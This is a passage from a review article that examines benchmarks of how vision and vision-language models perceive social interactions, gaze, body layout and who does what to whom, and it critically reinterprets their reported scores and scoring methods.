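In their later study, Garcia and Isik tested newer models on the same clips with a different measure, the odd-one-out judgments described earlier. They calculated how much of the variation in these judgments each model could explain. Because people's choices were noisy, a model could explain at most 21.3 per cent. The best captions-only model explained 13.4 per cent, slightly more than the best existing video model at 12.4 per cent. V-JEPA 2.1, a much newer video model, explained 5.8 per cent. Two vision-language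 models also explained less than the best captions-only model, but the researchers used their internal features rather than asking them for an answer.

V-JEPA 2.1 rose to 16.5 per cent after Garcia and Isik trained it on about 24,000 human judgments of the 200 training clips. When they trained it to reproduce the similarities between captions instead, it reached only 12.3 per cent. The video therefore contains enough information to beat the captions, and a vision model can learn to use that information, although the usual training methods don't seem to teach it to.

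### Twelve numbers for two people

Qin and Isik suspected that vision models were missing the arrangement of the two bodies in space. They used software that estimates the three-dimensional position of 45 joints on each person, which gives 270 coordinates for a pair. A second program corrected the depth, because the first used adult proportions and so placed children too far from the camera. The researchers left out 26 of the 250 clips because the software could not reliably track both people, and tested on 47 of the remaining clips.

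They used the same kind of regression on these coordinates as on the features of 351 vision models. The joints beat the average vision model on all five scales. They did better than 99 per cent of the models for facing and 98 per cent for physical interaction (the researchers' name for acting jointly), but about a quarter of the models beat them for distance and communicating. Of the five advantages over the average model, only the one for facing was statistically significant.

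Qin and Isik then reduced the 270 coordinates to twelve. For each person, they kept the position of the point between the eyes (x, y, z) and the direction the head faced (dx, dy, dz). This lowered the correlations by only 0.03 on average. When they also removed depth, leaving four numbers per person, the correlations were 0.29 lower than with the full set of joints.

Depth matters so much because a flat image can badly misrepresent distance. If one person stands half a metre to the left of another and three metres behind, they may appear to be almost touching, although they are √(0.5² + 3²), or just over three metres, apart. A flat image can also obscure whom someone is facing, because a head turned away from the camera may be facing someone further back or nobody.

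Qin and Isik conclude that most vision models lack explicit information about three-dimensional layout. Adding the twelve numbers to the models' own features improved predictions on every scale, by an average of 0.29 for facing and 0.15 for communicating. Models whose features best captured the layout also tended to predict the social ratings best, but how well the features captured the size of the scene was not linked to how well they predicted those ratings.

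However, another of their results suggests that "lack" may be too strong. They ran the regression on the internal features of the body-tracking model, which produces the joints, and those features did worse than the average vision model's. This model produces the whole layout except the corrected depth, so it must contain the information in some form. The weighted sum failed to extract that information, and it could have failed in the same way with the other models.

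The result can also be read as a finding about the ratings, which mostly measure whether there is an interaction and contain little information about each person's intention or the relation between them. The twelve numbers leave out hands, facial expressions and movement, and they give the direction of the head, which can differ from that of the gaze. Two colleagues sharing a joke and two neighbours having an argument could have the same twelve numbers. They could also correctly get the same rating for communicating, because both pairs are communicating. Qin and Isik give both dancing and fighting as examples of physical interaction, so two people carrying a box and two people fighting over it would both score high on the physical interaction scale.

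This would make layout a possible shortcut, since a model could do well on such a test without knowing whether two people are friends or opponents. Layout should be expected to predict distance and facing, because both are part of layout. But for communicating and physical interaction, the joints correlate with people's ratings at only about 0.45, so they account for roughly a fifth of the variation. The rest must come from something else, such as gestures and timing, or from noise in the ratings.

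Both readings can be true. Vision models may be bad at extracting layout, and a model that extracted it well might score well on these scales without inferring what the two people want.

### Asking a model for its ratings

Santavirta and colleagues asked for ratings directly instead of using a regression. They used 234 clips, mostly from Hollywood films and averaging 10.5 seconds, and two stills from each clip. Ten people rated every clip and still for each of 138 features, from "crying" and "eating" to personality traits and qualities of the interaction. The researchers then dropped two features that nobody had noticed in the films, leaving 136.

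The paper's main results come from GPT-4.1, a later model than the one in its title. GPT-4.1 received eight frames from each clip and a transcript of the speech, and rated all the features at once from 0 to 100. The researchers did this five times and averaged the ratings.

For the videos, the model's ratings correlated with the human average at 0.74. A single person's ratings correlated with the average of the other people at 0.66, so the model did better than a typical individual overall, and on 85 per cent of the features. However, when Santavirta and colleagues split the ten raters into two groups of five, the groups' averages correlated with each other at 0.81. For stills, the model's correlation was again 0.74, compared with 0.59 for individuals and 0.75 for groups of five.

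The University of Turku's press release *AI can evaluate social situations similar to humans* (2025) states that AI can interpret social features "almost as reliably as humans", and quotes Santavirta as saying that several people together are still more accurate.

The comparison with individuals favors the model because its score came from an average of five runs, while the individual had one attempt. Combining answers cancels out many errors, as it did with the PHASE films. By the same arithmetic as in the five-clip example, a correlation of 0.81 between groups of five means that a perfect predictor could reach about 0.95 for the videos, well above the model's 0.74.

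The average over 136 features also hides some weaknesses. The model scored 0.93 for "crying" but only 0.27 for "ignoring someone". It did considerably worse than individual people on that feature and on others, including "wanting something", "talking", "whispering", "yelling", "hitting or hurting someone" and "physically aggressive". The failures with voices may be due to the transcript, which doesn't show how loudly anyone speaks, and eight frames from a ten-second clip can easily miss a punch. But "wanting something" is an intention, and "ignoring someone" describes how one person responds to another. So several of the features on which the model was weakest are the ones that matter most for social perception.

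Models have improved quickly. In a preprint with the same title, Santavirta, Wu and Nummenmaa (2024) used an older GPT-4 model and two or four frames per clip, and reported a correlation of 0.53 for the videos, below that of individual people. The later study changed both the model and the number of frames, so we cannot tell from the videos alone which change helped. But the still images were the same in both studies, and the score for them rose from 0.61 to 0.74, so a better model was at least part of the reason.

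### Why the headlines disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the models are compared with. Garcia and colleagues compared their models with the noise ceiling, and most fell short of it. Santavirta and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 fell short of groups of people on videos, but their main result compares it with one person at a time. A correlation of 0.74 can count as a success or a failure depending on the comparison.

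The models also differed. Training an image model to name objects does little to teach it what an argument looks like, whereas GPT-4.1 was trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it about how people behave. When it rates a scene, it can combine this knowledge with what it extracts from the frames. In the study by Garcia and colleagues, only a language model given captions written by people could combine them. The results of the two studies are fairly consistent if GPT-4.1 can do some of the captioning itself.

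The effect of the method of questioning is harder to judge. Regression on internal features can miss information that a model would use in an answer, as the body-tracking model suggests, but it also gives the model 200 rated examples, while GPT-4.1 received none. None of these studies tested the same model both ways on the same clips. Garcia and Isik came closest by including vision-language models, but their main reference model, Qwen3-VL, has only about two billion parameters, and they never asked it to rate anything. Asking a current vision-language model to rate the 250 everyday clips would be a simple way to test how much the method matters.

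The films may also have been easier. Directors light and frame a scene so that the audience can tell what is happening, and actors make their feelings visible. The film clips were three times as long as the everyday ones, and some came with dialogue. GPT-4.1 may also have recognised famous scenes and known the plot. The dialogue can't be the main explanation, because the model did just as well on stills, which had no transcript. But the stills came from the same films, so acting, framing or a familiar plot could still have helped.

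The list of features probably matters too. Many of the 136 features describe one person's appearance or activity, such as being old or lying down, and a model can get these right without relating people to each other. Several of Garcia and colleagues' eight scales are about what happens between two people. Where the two studies overlap, their results differ less than their main findings suggest. Image models had trouble with acting jointly, and GPT-4.1 had trouble with ignoring, talking and hitting.

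GPT-4.1's high average is good evidence that vision-language models have become useful for rating films, but much weaker evidence that they perceive interactions as people do.

### Scoring signals that raters dispute

An average rating treats disagreement as noise around a single right answer. This works less well for questions on which trained observers may reasonably differ, such as whether someone sounds hesitant. In *Social Signal Bench*, Ravi, Bargum and colleagues (2026) tried to keep this disagreement in the answer key. The task is to identify which of ten signals, including agreement, stress, hesitation and scepticism, a person shows in a clip of 5 to 20 seconds. The video test set has 2,372 clips from online videos, sales calls and recorded conversations. Only one speaker is clearly visible in each clip, so the benchmark covers one side of a conversation, not two people interacting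 in the same space.

At least three trained raters watched each recording, marked when they noticed a signal, and gave their confidence as low (0.33), medium (0.66) or high (1). If n raters mark the same signal at the same moment, with an average confidence of c, the strength of the evidence is

s = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ.

For two raters with medium confidence, s is 1 − 0.34² = 0.88, and for three with low confidence, it is 1 − 0.67³ = 0.70. The weight of a signal in a clip is the average of s over the parts of the clip where raters marked the signal.

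Models receive a score called evidence-weighted F1. Ordinary F1 is twice the number of correct labels divided by the number of labels the model gave plus the number in the answer key. It treats every label as equally certain and every mistake as equally bad. The new version pairs the model's labels with those in the key and gives full credit for an exact match, 0.66 for a closely related signal and 0.33 for a more distantly related one. The score is

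2S / (N + W),

where S adds up credit × weight over all pairs and W is the total weight of the signals in the key. N is the total weight of the signals that the model's labels were paired with, plus 1 for each label that matched nothing. The final score uses the pairing that gives the highest result over the whole test set.

Ravi and colleagues illustrate this with a clip on which the raters disagree. Three raters confidently marked stress, which gives it a weight of 0.90. One unsure rater marked hesitation, which gets a weight of 0.25. (The formula actually gives 0.33 for one trained rater with low confidence, which would change the scores slightly.) The two weights add up to W = 1.15. A model that answers only "stress" has S = 0.90 and N = 0.90, so it scores 1.80 / 2.05 = 0.88. The table shows the scores for several answers alongside what they would score if both signals had a weight of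 1.

| Model's answer | Both signals weighted equally | Weighted by evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stress and hesitation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stress only | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Hesitation only | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Frustration and hesitation | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Stress, hesitation and an unrelated signal | 0.80 | 0.70 |

This result is sensible because it penalises a model only slightly for missing a signal that one unsure rater noticed, but heavily for missing one that everybody noticed. However, the formula counts only evidence in favour of a signal. If the single rater had been highly confident about hesitation, the weight for hesitation would have been 1 − (1 − 1)¹ = 1, more than the weight for stress, even though the other two raters saw nothing. Ravi and colleagues acknowledge that the weight measures the amount of evidence and not agreement. It therefore handles uncertain raters well but does little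 about raters who confidently contradict each other.

Trained raters and leading general-purpose models both scored low on the video test, at around 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. The best general-purpose model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, scored 40.9, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 40.4 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 39.6. Five trained raters, who labelled 313 of the test clips by themselves, averaged 38.9.

People scored so low partly because the five raters in this comparison saw only the short clip, while the raters who created the answer key could watch the whole recording, usually between half a minute and three minutes. Some signals may be impossible to recognise without knowing what came before. The key also combines several people's observations, so someone who notices only some of them loses marks. On clips where the key had no signals, the five raters still marked at least one 53 per cent of the time.

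However, the models' scores do not show that they have reached human level. Ravi and colleagues also calculated what a system would score if it ignored the video and gave the same answer for every clip. On the 313 clips, the best such answer scored 39.1, slightly more than the trained raters. This comparison slightly favours the fixed answer, because the researchers chose it after checking which one worked best on these clips. Still, if trained raters who watch the clips score no higher than a fixed answer, a score of about 40 is very little evidence of perception. The models' scores come from the full test set, so they are not directly comparable with the raters' score or the fixed answer's.

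Ravi and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, on labels made in the same way, and its score rose from 20.6 to 44.0. Some of this gain may come from learning how often these raters use each label. The score fell to 22.1 when the researchers muted the sound, which might suggest that the model relied heavily on it. The score fell to 15.4 when they blacked out the picture, mostly because the model then reported no signals at all for 92 per cent of the clips. Giving the same guess for every clip would probably have scored far higher, so this drop may not show how much the model relied on the picture.

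The benchmark's separate question about engagement is more informative. It asks whether the speaker is engaged, neutral or disengaged, and the score is the average of the F1 scores for the three answers. A model that always gives the same answer can score at most 33.3, because two of the three F1 scores will be zero. Both general-purpose models scored above that limit, GPT-6.1 Sol only just, at 33.5, and Muse Spark 1.3 moderately, at 43.0. The specially trained model scored 58.4. It scored 63.5 without sound and 14.1 without the picture, which suggests that it judged engagement mainly from the speaker's appearance.

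The results for the ten signals lack a score for several people's combined answers. Santavirta and colleagues found that groups of five were much more consistent than individuals, and Ravi and colleagues could combine their five raters' answers in the same way. If the combined answers scored well above 39, the clips would contain signals that current models miss. If they stayed near 39, the problem would lie in the short clips, the answer key or the scoring, and even a better model could score little higher.

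## Reading gaze and posture

The twelve numbers that Qin and Isik kept for each pair of people include which way each head faces, but not where the eyes are looking, which can add a lot of information. Kim and Pavlakos (2026), in *Understanding Multimodal Social Interaction Beyond the Image Plane*, give the example of six people playing a party game, one of whom says "I think you are lying." The words alone may not be enough to tell whom the speaker means, so the other players watch the speaker's gaze, head and gestures. Gaze also shows what two people are attending to together, and it can reveal what someone is about to do. If Anna looks at the van before she lifts the box, Ben can guess where the box is going and which end to take.

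### When the head points one way and the eyes another

Before a model can use gaze to understand a social interaction, it has to work out what a person is looking at. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests this step on its own. The researchers photographed one person sitting at a table with two, three or four objects, such as a kettle and some tulips, and told the person which object to look at. The camera stood in front or to one side, and the objects were close together or far apart. The models had to pick the object from a list of names, and the correct answer was the one the person had been told to look at.

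The main set of 1,360 photos also controls head direction. For some photos, the man turned his head however he liked. For others, he pointed both his head and his eyes at one object, then kept his head still and moved only his eyes to each of the other objects. This second group provides minimal pairs, which are items that differ only in the feature that changes the right answer, here the direction of his eyes.

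The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the head was free to turn.

| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94 | 88 | 76 |
| Gaze-LLE (specialist gaze model) | 78 | 67 | 47 |
| Moondream2 (vision-language model with a built-in gaze function) | 78 | 58 | 41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 46 | 31 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 59 | 39 | 28 |
| Chance level | 50 | 33 | 25 |

The gap is very large, and most models show it. In a preliminary round, 94 of 111 vision-language models did not do significantly better than guessing. The human figures come from 59 people who judged an earlier set of 900 photos of two women. Zhang and colleagues describe the two sets as roughly equally hard, and GPT-4o's scores on them differ by at most seven points, so the comparison seems fair. But people never saw the photos in which the head misleads, so we don't know how often it would mislead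 them.

Low resolution is unlikely to explain most of this gap, even though eyes take up few pixels. The people answered 89 per cent of the questions correctly using photos of only 448 by 448 pixels. On 100 of the main photos, GPT-5.2 scored 39 per cent at that size, 34 per cent at 896 by 896 and 39 per cent at 1,024 by 1,024. With so few photos, the results at the larger sizes could be off by nine or ten points, so higher resolution might help modestly, but not enough to bring the model near the human score.

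The models might also have mixed up the objects' names. The researchers had another vision-language model, Moondream3, point to the named objects, and it got only 25 of 8,000 wrong. This shows that one model can easily match the names to the objects, but others may not. In a more direct test, the researchers listed the objects from left to right in the prompt, which raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by only two points.

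The minimal pairs suggest that GPT-5.2 relied more on the direction of the head than on the eyes. When only the eyes changed between photos, it gave the same answer for the whole group 58 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent expected by chance. It was right in 45 per cent of the photos where head and eyes agreed and in 28 per cent of the misleading ones, where they disagreed. (A small part of this difference may arise because more of the misleading photos come from tables with more objects, where a guess is less likely to be right. A table with four objects gives three misleading photos for each head position, and a table with two gives only one.) In the misleading photos with widely spaced objects, GPT-5.2 chose the object the head faced 62 per cent of the time, not counting answers that matched neither the head nor the eyes. GPT-4o, the older model, gave the eyes a little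 more weight.

The head's direction influences GPT-5.2's answers, but many of its mistakes must have another cause. A model that followed the head perfectly would score 100 per cent when head and eyes agree and zero when they don't. GPT-5.2's score of 45 per cent means that it often failed to work out where the head was pointing, although the head is much larger than the eyes.

### Is the training data to blame?

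Zhang and colleagues suspect that models learn to rely on the head because most training images show head and eyes pointing the same way, and few show the eyes clearly. To test this, they trained Gaze-LLE further on 70 per cent of their own photos. On photos held back for testing, its accuracy rose from 16 to 34 per cent where head and eyes disagreed, and from 63 to 70 per cent where they agreed. The architecture didn't change, so it can't be the only cause of the bias.

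This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gaze-LLE is not a vision-language model and can't answer questions in words. The researchers also split the photos at random, so the same man at the same table probably appears in both the training and the test photos. The model got 98 per cent of the training photos right, but it was still wrong on two-thirds of the test photos in which head direction was misleading.

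Training data also matters for other specialist models. *Gaze4HRI* (2026) tested systems that estimate the direction of a person's gaze, and most made larger errors as the angle between head and eyes grew. For one system trained on a dataset called Gaze360, each extra degree between head and eyes added 0.99 degrees of error, about what one would expect if the system simply reported where the head was pointing. Systems trained on another dataset, ETH-X, were affected much less.

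### From one person's gaze to two people's

Head direction is often a good enough guide to where someone is looking in everyday photos. Gaze-LLE and Moondream2 had both matched human accuracy on GazeFollow, a large set of such photos, before they did much worse at the table. *Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark called EyeVLM from GazeFollow and two collections of video frames, one from YouTube shows and one of children with adults.

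EyeVLM has four tasks, and the prompt always gives the position of each relevant head. In gaze following, the model must give the coordinates of the point one person is looking at. The other three tasks are yes-or-no questions about two people: whether one is looking at the other's head, whether they are looking at each other (mutual gaze), and whether they are looking at the same thing (shared attention).

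For gaze following, the researchers treat each picture as one unit wide and one unit high and measure the distance between the model's point and the annotated one. If a person is looking at (0.8, 0.1) and the model answers (0.5, 0.5), the error is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. They also report the angle between the predicted and annotated directions. They score the yes-or-no tasks with the ordinary F1 described earlier, on a test set with equal numbers of true and false pairs.

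The table shows results on 1,000 samples per task. The last row is calculated from the definition of F1 and does not appear in the paper. A model that always answers yes correctly identifies all 500 true pairs but gives 1,000 yes answers, so its F1 score is 2 × 500 / (1,000 + 500) = 0.67.

| | Distance error | Angle error | Looking at a head (F1) | Mutual gaze (F1) | Shared attention (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
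| MTGS (specialist gaze model) | 0.096 | 11.0° | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.131 | 16.4° | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.164 | 22.4° | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.211 | 29.9° | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 0.107 | 14.2° | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Always "yes" | – | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

On the full GazeFollow test set, one human annotator has a distance error of 0.096 and an angle error of 11 degrees, so the specialist model is about as accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro is clearly less accurate than either, but much more accurate than the small open model.

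Wang and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are much closer to specialist models on questions about two people than on gaze following. This is right for mutual gaze, but the F1 scores for shared attention overstate how well the vision-language models do. Gemini scores only 0.06 higher than always answering yes would, while MTGS scores 0.15 higher. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B scores lower than always answering yes.

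The researchers found the same weakness in a blind test of Qwen3-VL-8B, which gave the model the question and the positions of the heads but no images. Its F1 for mutual gaze was 0.69 blind and 0.79 with the images. This gap understates how much the images helped, because the blind model answered yes to 91 per cent of the pairs. Answering yes so often can raise F1, but it doesn't raise average precision, which measures how well a model's confidence ranks true pairs above false ones. Guessing gives an average precision of about 0.5 on this test set. For mutual gaze, the model scored 0.53 without the images and 0.73 with them. For shared attention, it scored 0.49 and 0.54, so even with the images it was barely better than guessing.

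Shared attention is harder to judge than mutual gaze because the target isn't specified in the prompt. For mutual gaze, the prompt identifies both heads, and the model only has to check whether each person is facing the other. For shared attention, it has to follow two lines of sight and decide whether they meet at the same target. Small errors also matter more. If the target is two metres away, an error of 16 degrees puts the end of one line about 60 centimetres off, and the other person's line may be off in the opposite direction.

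The shared-attention labels in these collections also include only pairs who are both looking at the same person's head, so EyeVLM doesn't test whether a model can tell that Anna and Ben are both looking at the box. Two strangers watching the same street performer would count as sharing attention even if they weren't interacting.

How models get the answers right is less clear. Step-by-step reasoning and two worked examples reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's angle error in gaze following from 48.5 to 30.7 degrees, but did not help with the questions about two people. (Models in the table study were asked to answer with a letter and no written reasoning, so those scores may understate what some of them can do.) Wang and colleagues suggest that models answer the two-person questions partly from general knowledge of social situations. If so, a model might say that two people are looking at each other because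 it recognises a television interview. The blind test can't detect this because it removes the setting along with the eyes, so blurring only the heads would be a better test.

Fine-tuning halved Qwen3-VL-8B's angle error, even though the researchers left the part of the model that processes images unchanged. That part must already have extracted much of the necessary information, and the rest of the model had to learn to use it. This result, from an actual vision-language model, supports the idea that better training data would help. But since heads and eyes usually point the same way in ordinary photos, the model may only have learned to follow heads more accurately. Testing the fine-tuned model on the photos of the man at the table would show whether it also learned to follow eyes.

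### Finding a missing ball

*Spot the Ball* (Balamurugan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, turns an old newspaper puzzle into a benchmark. The viewer sees a sports frame with the ball removed and has to work out from the players where it was. The researchers took 150 frames from football, basketball and volleyball broadcasts, recorded where the ball was, and removed the ball with an image generator that filled in the background. They then checked by eye for leftover traces such as shadows.

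A grid of 6 by 10 cells covers each picture, and an answer is correct if it names any cell that the ball touches. The ball touches a little over two cells on average, so a random guess is right about 4 per cent of the time. But balls tend to be near the middle, and based on the positions the researchers report, a random guess among the 15 central cells would be right about 5 per cent of the time in football and 9 per cent in basketball.

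Fifty people per sport made three guesses for each picture, and their accuracy ranged from 19 to 34 per cent depending on the sport. None of the four models exceeded 17 per cent in any sport. The models' guesses were also farther from the ball. In volleyball, people's guesses were 72 pixels away on average, and the models' were 143 to 173 pixels away. The difference was much smaller in football, where people's guesses were 113 pixels away and the models' were 136 to 143.

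The models seem to have relied on guessing that the ball was near a player. About 90 per cent of their guesses put it there, compared with 65 to 75 per cent of people's guesses, while 52 per cent of the actual balls were near a player. This strategy works badly in volleyball, where players hit the ball away instead of holding it.

Balamurugan and colleagues also say that models default to the centre of the picture, but their results don't show that models do this more than people. In football and basketball, people chose the central cells more often than any of the models did. In volleyball, Gemini was the only model that chose them more often than people, and the difference was slight. In basketball, all four models also chose the central cells less often than the ball was there.

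Telling the models to consider where the players were looking helped only sometimes. Asking them first to describe the players' positions, gaze and posture made their explanations mention gaze more often, but didn't reliably improve their guesses. For Llama in volleyball, it raised the average error from 173 to 273 pixels. In one sample answer in the supplement to *Spot the Ball* (2026), Gemini writes that it is hard to be certain where the players are looking without seeing their eyes clearly. A volleyball player in these pictures covers only about 6,600 pixels, the area of an 81 by 81 square, so the eyes can't be more than a few pixels wide, and people too must have relied largely on heads and bodies.

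The four models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and two open models with 7 and 11 billion parameters. All were small or built for speed, and already old by the time of the conference. Gemini 3.1 Pro's much better results on EyeVLM suggest that a newer model might also do better here, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

### One cue or several

The photos of the man at the table isolate a single cue. If a model gives the same answer when only his eyes change, it isn't using them, and it can't make up for that with what it knows about kettles or tulips. But the man is alone, so the test contains no social interaction.

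*Spot the Ball* is at the other extreme, because a model has to combine cues from several players unless one player's cues are enough to locate the ball. One player's gaze gives a direction but not a distance, so the ball could be anywhere along that line. A second player's gaze can locate the ball where the two lines cross, and a raised arm may show who is about to hit it. But a wrong answer could mean that the model misjudged which way a head was turned, failed to combine two directions or didn't understand the game. EyeVLM lies in between. Comparing its tasks shows that models are worse at telling whether two people are looking at the same third person than whether two people are facing each other, but researchers can't tell how much either result depends on the eyes.

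All three use still pictures, which lose the depth that Qin and Isik found so useful for predicting people's ratings. Kim and Pavlakos measured how much depth and motion help, using videos of games in which players try to work out who is lying. Their system had to identify the person a speaker meant by "you". With the same language model, accuracy averaged 61 per cent from the dialogue alone, 67 per cent with an earlier method that added positions in the flat image, and 75 per cent with their method, which adds three-dimensional positions and the speaker's movements. Some of this gain comes from other changes in the design, but three-dimensional positions also beat flat ones in controlled comparisons. With a stronger language model, their method beat the earlier one by ten points on one set of videos but by only 0.2 on the other. Their system estimates attention from the direction of the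 head, not the pupils, which suggests that head direction helps show who someone is talking to.

Newer still-image tests can at least cover depth. *LookAnything* (2026) includes questions about whether what a person is looking at is nearer to or farther from the camera than the person's head.

A single frame can't show the order of events. If Anna looks at the door and Ben then turns to look at it too, he is probably following her gaze. If both turn at the same moment, they may have heard a knock. A photo taken a second later looks the same in both cases. Wang and colleagues removed frames close to the start or end of a shared look because the labels there are ambiguous. They expect video to help in unclear cases but not to close the gap in gaze following by itself, since specialist models have gained little from it so far. That may be true for locating what one person is looking at, but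 judging whether one person's look caused another's requires at least two moments in time.

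## Identifying who is doing what with whom

A model can recognise that a picture shows a push and still be wrong about who pushed whom. In a room with six people, it also has to pick out the two who are interacting. Some benchmarks test this by having the model identify a person instead of giving a label, for example by naming a colour, drawing a box around someone, or picking a player's number.

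*ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) tests this in the simplest way, with 192 generated images in which a man in red and a man in blue act out one of 12 actions, such as pushing, feeding or chasing. Each action appears with red acting on blue and with blue acting on red, so knowing what usually happens in such scenes doesn't help. Eight open vision-language models correctly identified the man performing the action in 92 to 100 per cent of the images.

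Most of the mistakes were about chasing. InternVL3.5-8B named the chaser correctly in only one of 16 images, so it nearly always picked the man being chased. Two other models got nine right. Two more got all 16 right, so the images must contain enough information to identify the chaser, although Abtahi and Maksud suggest that a still image doesn't make the roles in a chase clear enough.

Models had more trouble matching a picture to a sentence. InternVL3.5-8B almost always identified who was acting in the pictures without chasing, and it always did so in a set of Japanese sentences that mention the other man first. When Abtahi and Maksud asked whether such a sentence fitted the picture, the model was right only 54.5 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, because it accepted 90 per cent of the wrong sentences. A model that can tell who is doing what can therefore still score low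 on this kind of question if it tends to answer yes.

### Drawing a box around the right person

Aparcedo, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, tested models on real video. They merged six existing video collections into 11,814 pairs of a clip and a text, such as "A man in a suit walks into the room and sits down". The model has to draw a box around the main subject, here the man, in every frame. The score for one frame is

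overlap = (area inside both boxes) / (area inside at least one box),

where one box is the model's and the other is the reference answer. Suppose the correct box around Anna is 4 units wide and 10 high, and the model draws a box of the same size 1 unit too far to the right. The boxes share an area of 3 × 10 = 30 and together cover 5 × 10 = 50, so the overlap is 0.6. In the next frame the model's box is exact, which gives 1. In the third frame the model draws the box around Ben, who is standing well away from Anna, which gives 0. The score for the clip is the average, (0.6 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.53.

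A model that drew a loose box around Anna in all three frames could also score 0.53 without ever confusing her with Ben. The average therefore doesn't show how often a model chose the wrong person, which matters more here than how tightly the box fits.

To compare types of interaction, Aparcedo and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini sort the captions by kind of participant (such as human–human or human–object), whether a single frame could show what the caption describes, and type of interaction. The 14 types include physical, supportive, cooperative and competitive, and a caption can have several. People then reviewed the labels and corrected mistakes. According to the supplement to *VISTA*, GPT-4o mini received only the captions. If a caption says only that two people are holding a box, its label can't show whether they are carrying it or fighting over it.

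Two people and GPT-4o mini also labelled the same 113 samples independently. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two people agree on 90 per cent of captions and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The two people who labelled the captions had a kappa of 0.98 for the participants, 0.77 for whether one frame is enough, and 0.83 for the types of interaction. Agreement between people and GPT-4o mini was lower, at 0.76, 0.69 and 0.67. For example, GPT-4o mini labelled "fat man takes out his gun" as no interaction and a bear crossing the road with her cubs as human–animal. People seem to understand the categories in much the same way, but GPT-4o mini's labels needed the review.

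The table shows the average overlap, multiplied by 100, for six of the eleven models. "Short text" means a phrase that only identifies the subject, such as "A man in a suit". "Full text" includes what the subject is doing.

| Model | All texts | Short text | Full text | Human–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 64.0 | 62.9 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| CogVLM | 54.7 | 60.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 |
| InternVL 2.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 49.2 |
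| Grounding DINO | 34.6 | 37.8 | 32.3 | 29.9 |
| LLaVA-Grounding | 27.1 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 28.4 |
| Ferret | 20.5 | 17.7 | 22.7 | 26.4 |

In a figure caption, Aparcedo and colleagues call CogVLM the best model, but in their results table Qwen3-VL scores more than nine points higher. They left out the GPT and Gemini models because they considered them unreliable at drawing boxes. They report no human baseline.

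The difference between short and full texts suggests that the scores depend little on understanding the interaction. A description of what the man is doing raised Qwen3-VL's score by only 1.6 points, and it lowered CogVLM's by ten. If a model can find the right person about as well without this description, the test mostly measures whether it can find a man in a suit. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because some of the short texts keep an action, such as "holding a cup".)

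The relation matters more when nothing else distinguishes the candidates. CogVLM boxed the wrong horse when given "the horse walking behind the other horse", but it succeeded with "a man in a suit runs to a woman with long hair", where the clothes are enough to find the man.

Aparcedo and colleagues conclude that models struggle when both participants are of the same kind. The average score across all models was 51.6 for human–animal pairs and 31.1 for animal–animal pairs. But when the supplement to *VISTA* compares all mixed pairs with all same-kind pairs, the gap is 8.5 points for CogVLM and only 0.65 for Qwen3-VL, and two models did better on same-kind pairs. Qwen3-VL also scored higher on human–human pairs than it did overall. It may be better at using relations to tell participants apart, or the people in these clips may usually look different enough that it doesn't need to.

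Motion also seems to matter little. Qwen3-VL scored 64.8 on captions that one frame could illustrate and 64.3 on captions that describe a change over time. A caption such as "The man turns his head" describes a movement, but a model can find him from any single frame if he is the only man in the clip.

### Do models read social meaning into plain scenes?

Aparcedo and colleagues report that models do best on interactions with clear physical signs, such as contact or movement, and worse on emotional interactions or those where someone is only watching. They are inconsistent about the social and supportive types, which they list first among those that models handle well and later among the weakest.

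They also argue that many vision-language models read too much social meaning into what they see, which they call "semantic-intent inflation". They say a model shown someone leaning on a table tends to interpret the scene through feelings and intentions, and so pays too little attention to where people are and how they move. They suspect this comes from training on conversations and emotional content.

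The main example from Aparcedo and colleagues doesn't support this. The caption was "an adult leans on a white table on stage", and the model drew a box around an adult. They say it should have used the table to work out that the caption meant a child. But the caption is wrong about the person's age, and a model that looks for an adult when asked for one hasn't added any social meaning. The box also shows only where the model located the subject, and the model could have chosen the wrong person for many reasons.

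To test directly whether models over-read social scenes, researchers could ask them to describe physically simple scenes in their own words, then count how often they mention feelings or intentions that people don't. When Zhang and colleagues did something similar with animated triangles, the models attributed less intention than people did. Models might behave differently with real people on screen, but so far over-reading is a hypothesis supported by only a few examples.

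The results for cooperation and competition are even less informative, because these types make up only 1.0 and 0.2 per cent of the data. If these are shares of the clips, about 118 clips are cooperative and 24 are competitive. The confidence interval for Qwen3-VL's overall score, given in the supplement to *VISTA*, implies that its scores for single clips have a standard deviation of about 29 points. An average over 24 such clips could easily be off by 12 points in either direction, and an average over 118 by about five. Aparcedo and colleagues write that they draw quantitative conclusions only from types with enough samples, but they also describe competitive actions as harder for models than cooperative ones.

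More clips alone would not solve the problem, because a model asked to find "the woman in the green jacket pulling the rope" can draw a perfect box around her even if it cannot tell a tug-of-war from two people hauling in a boat.

### Keeping track of a conversation

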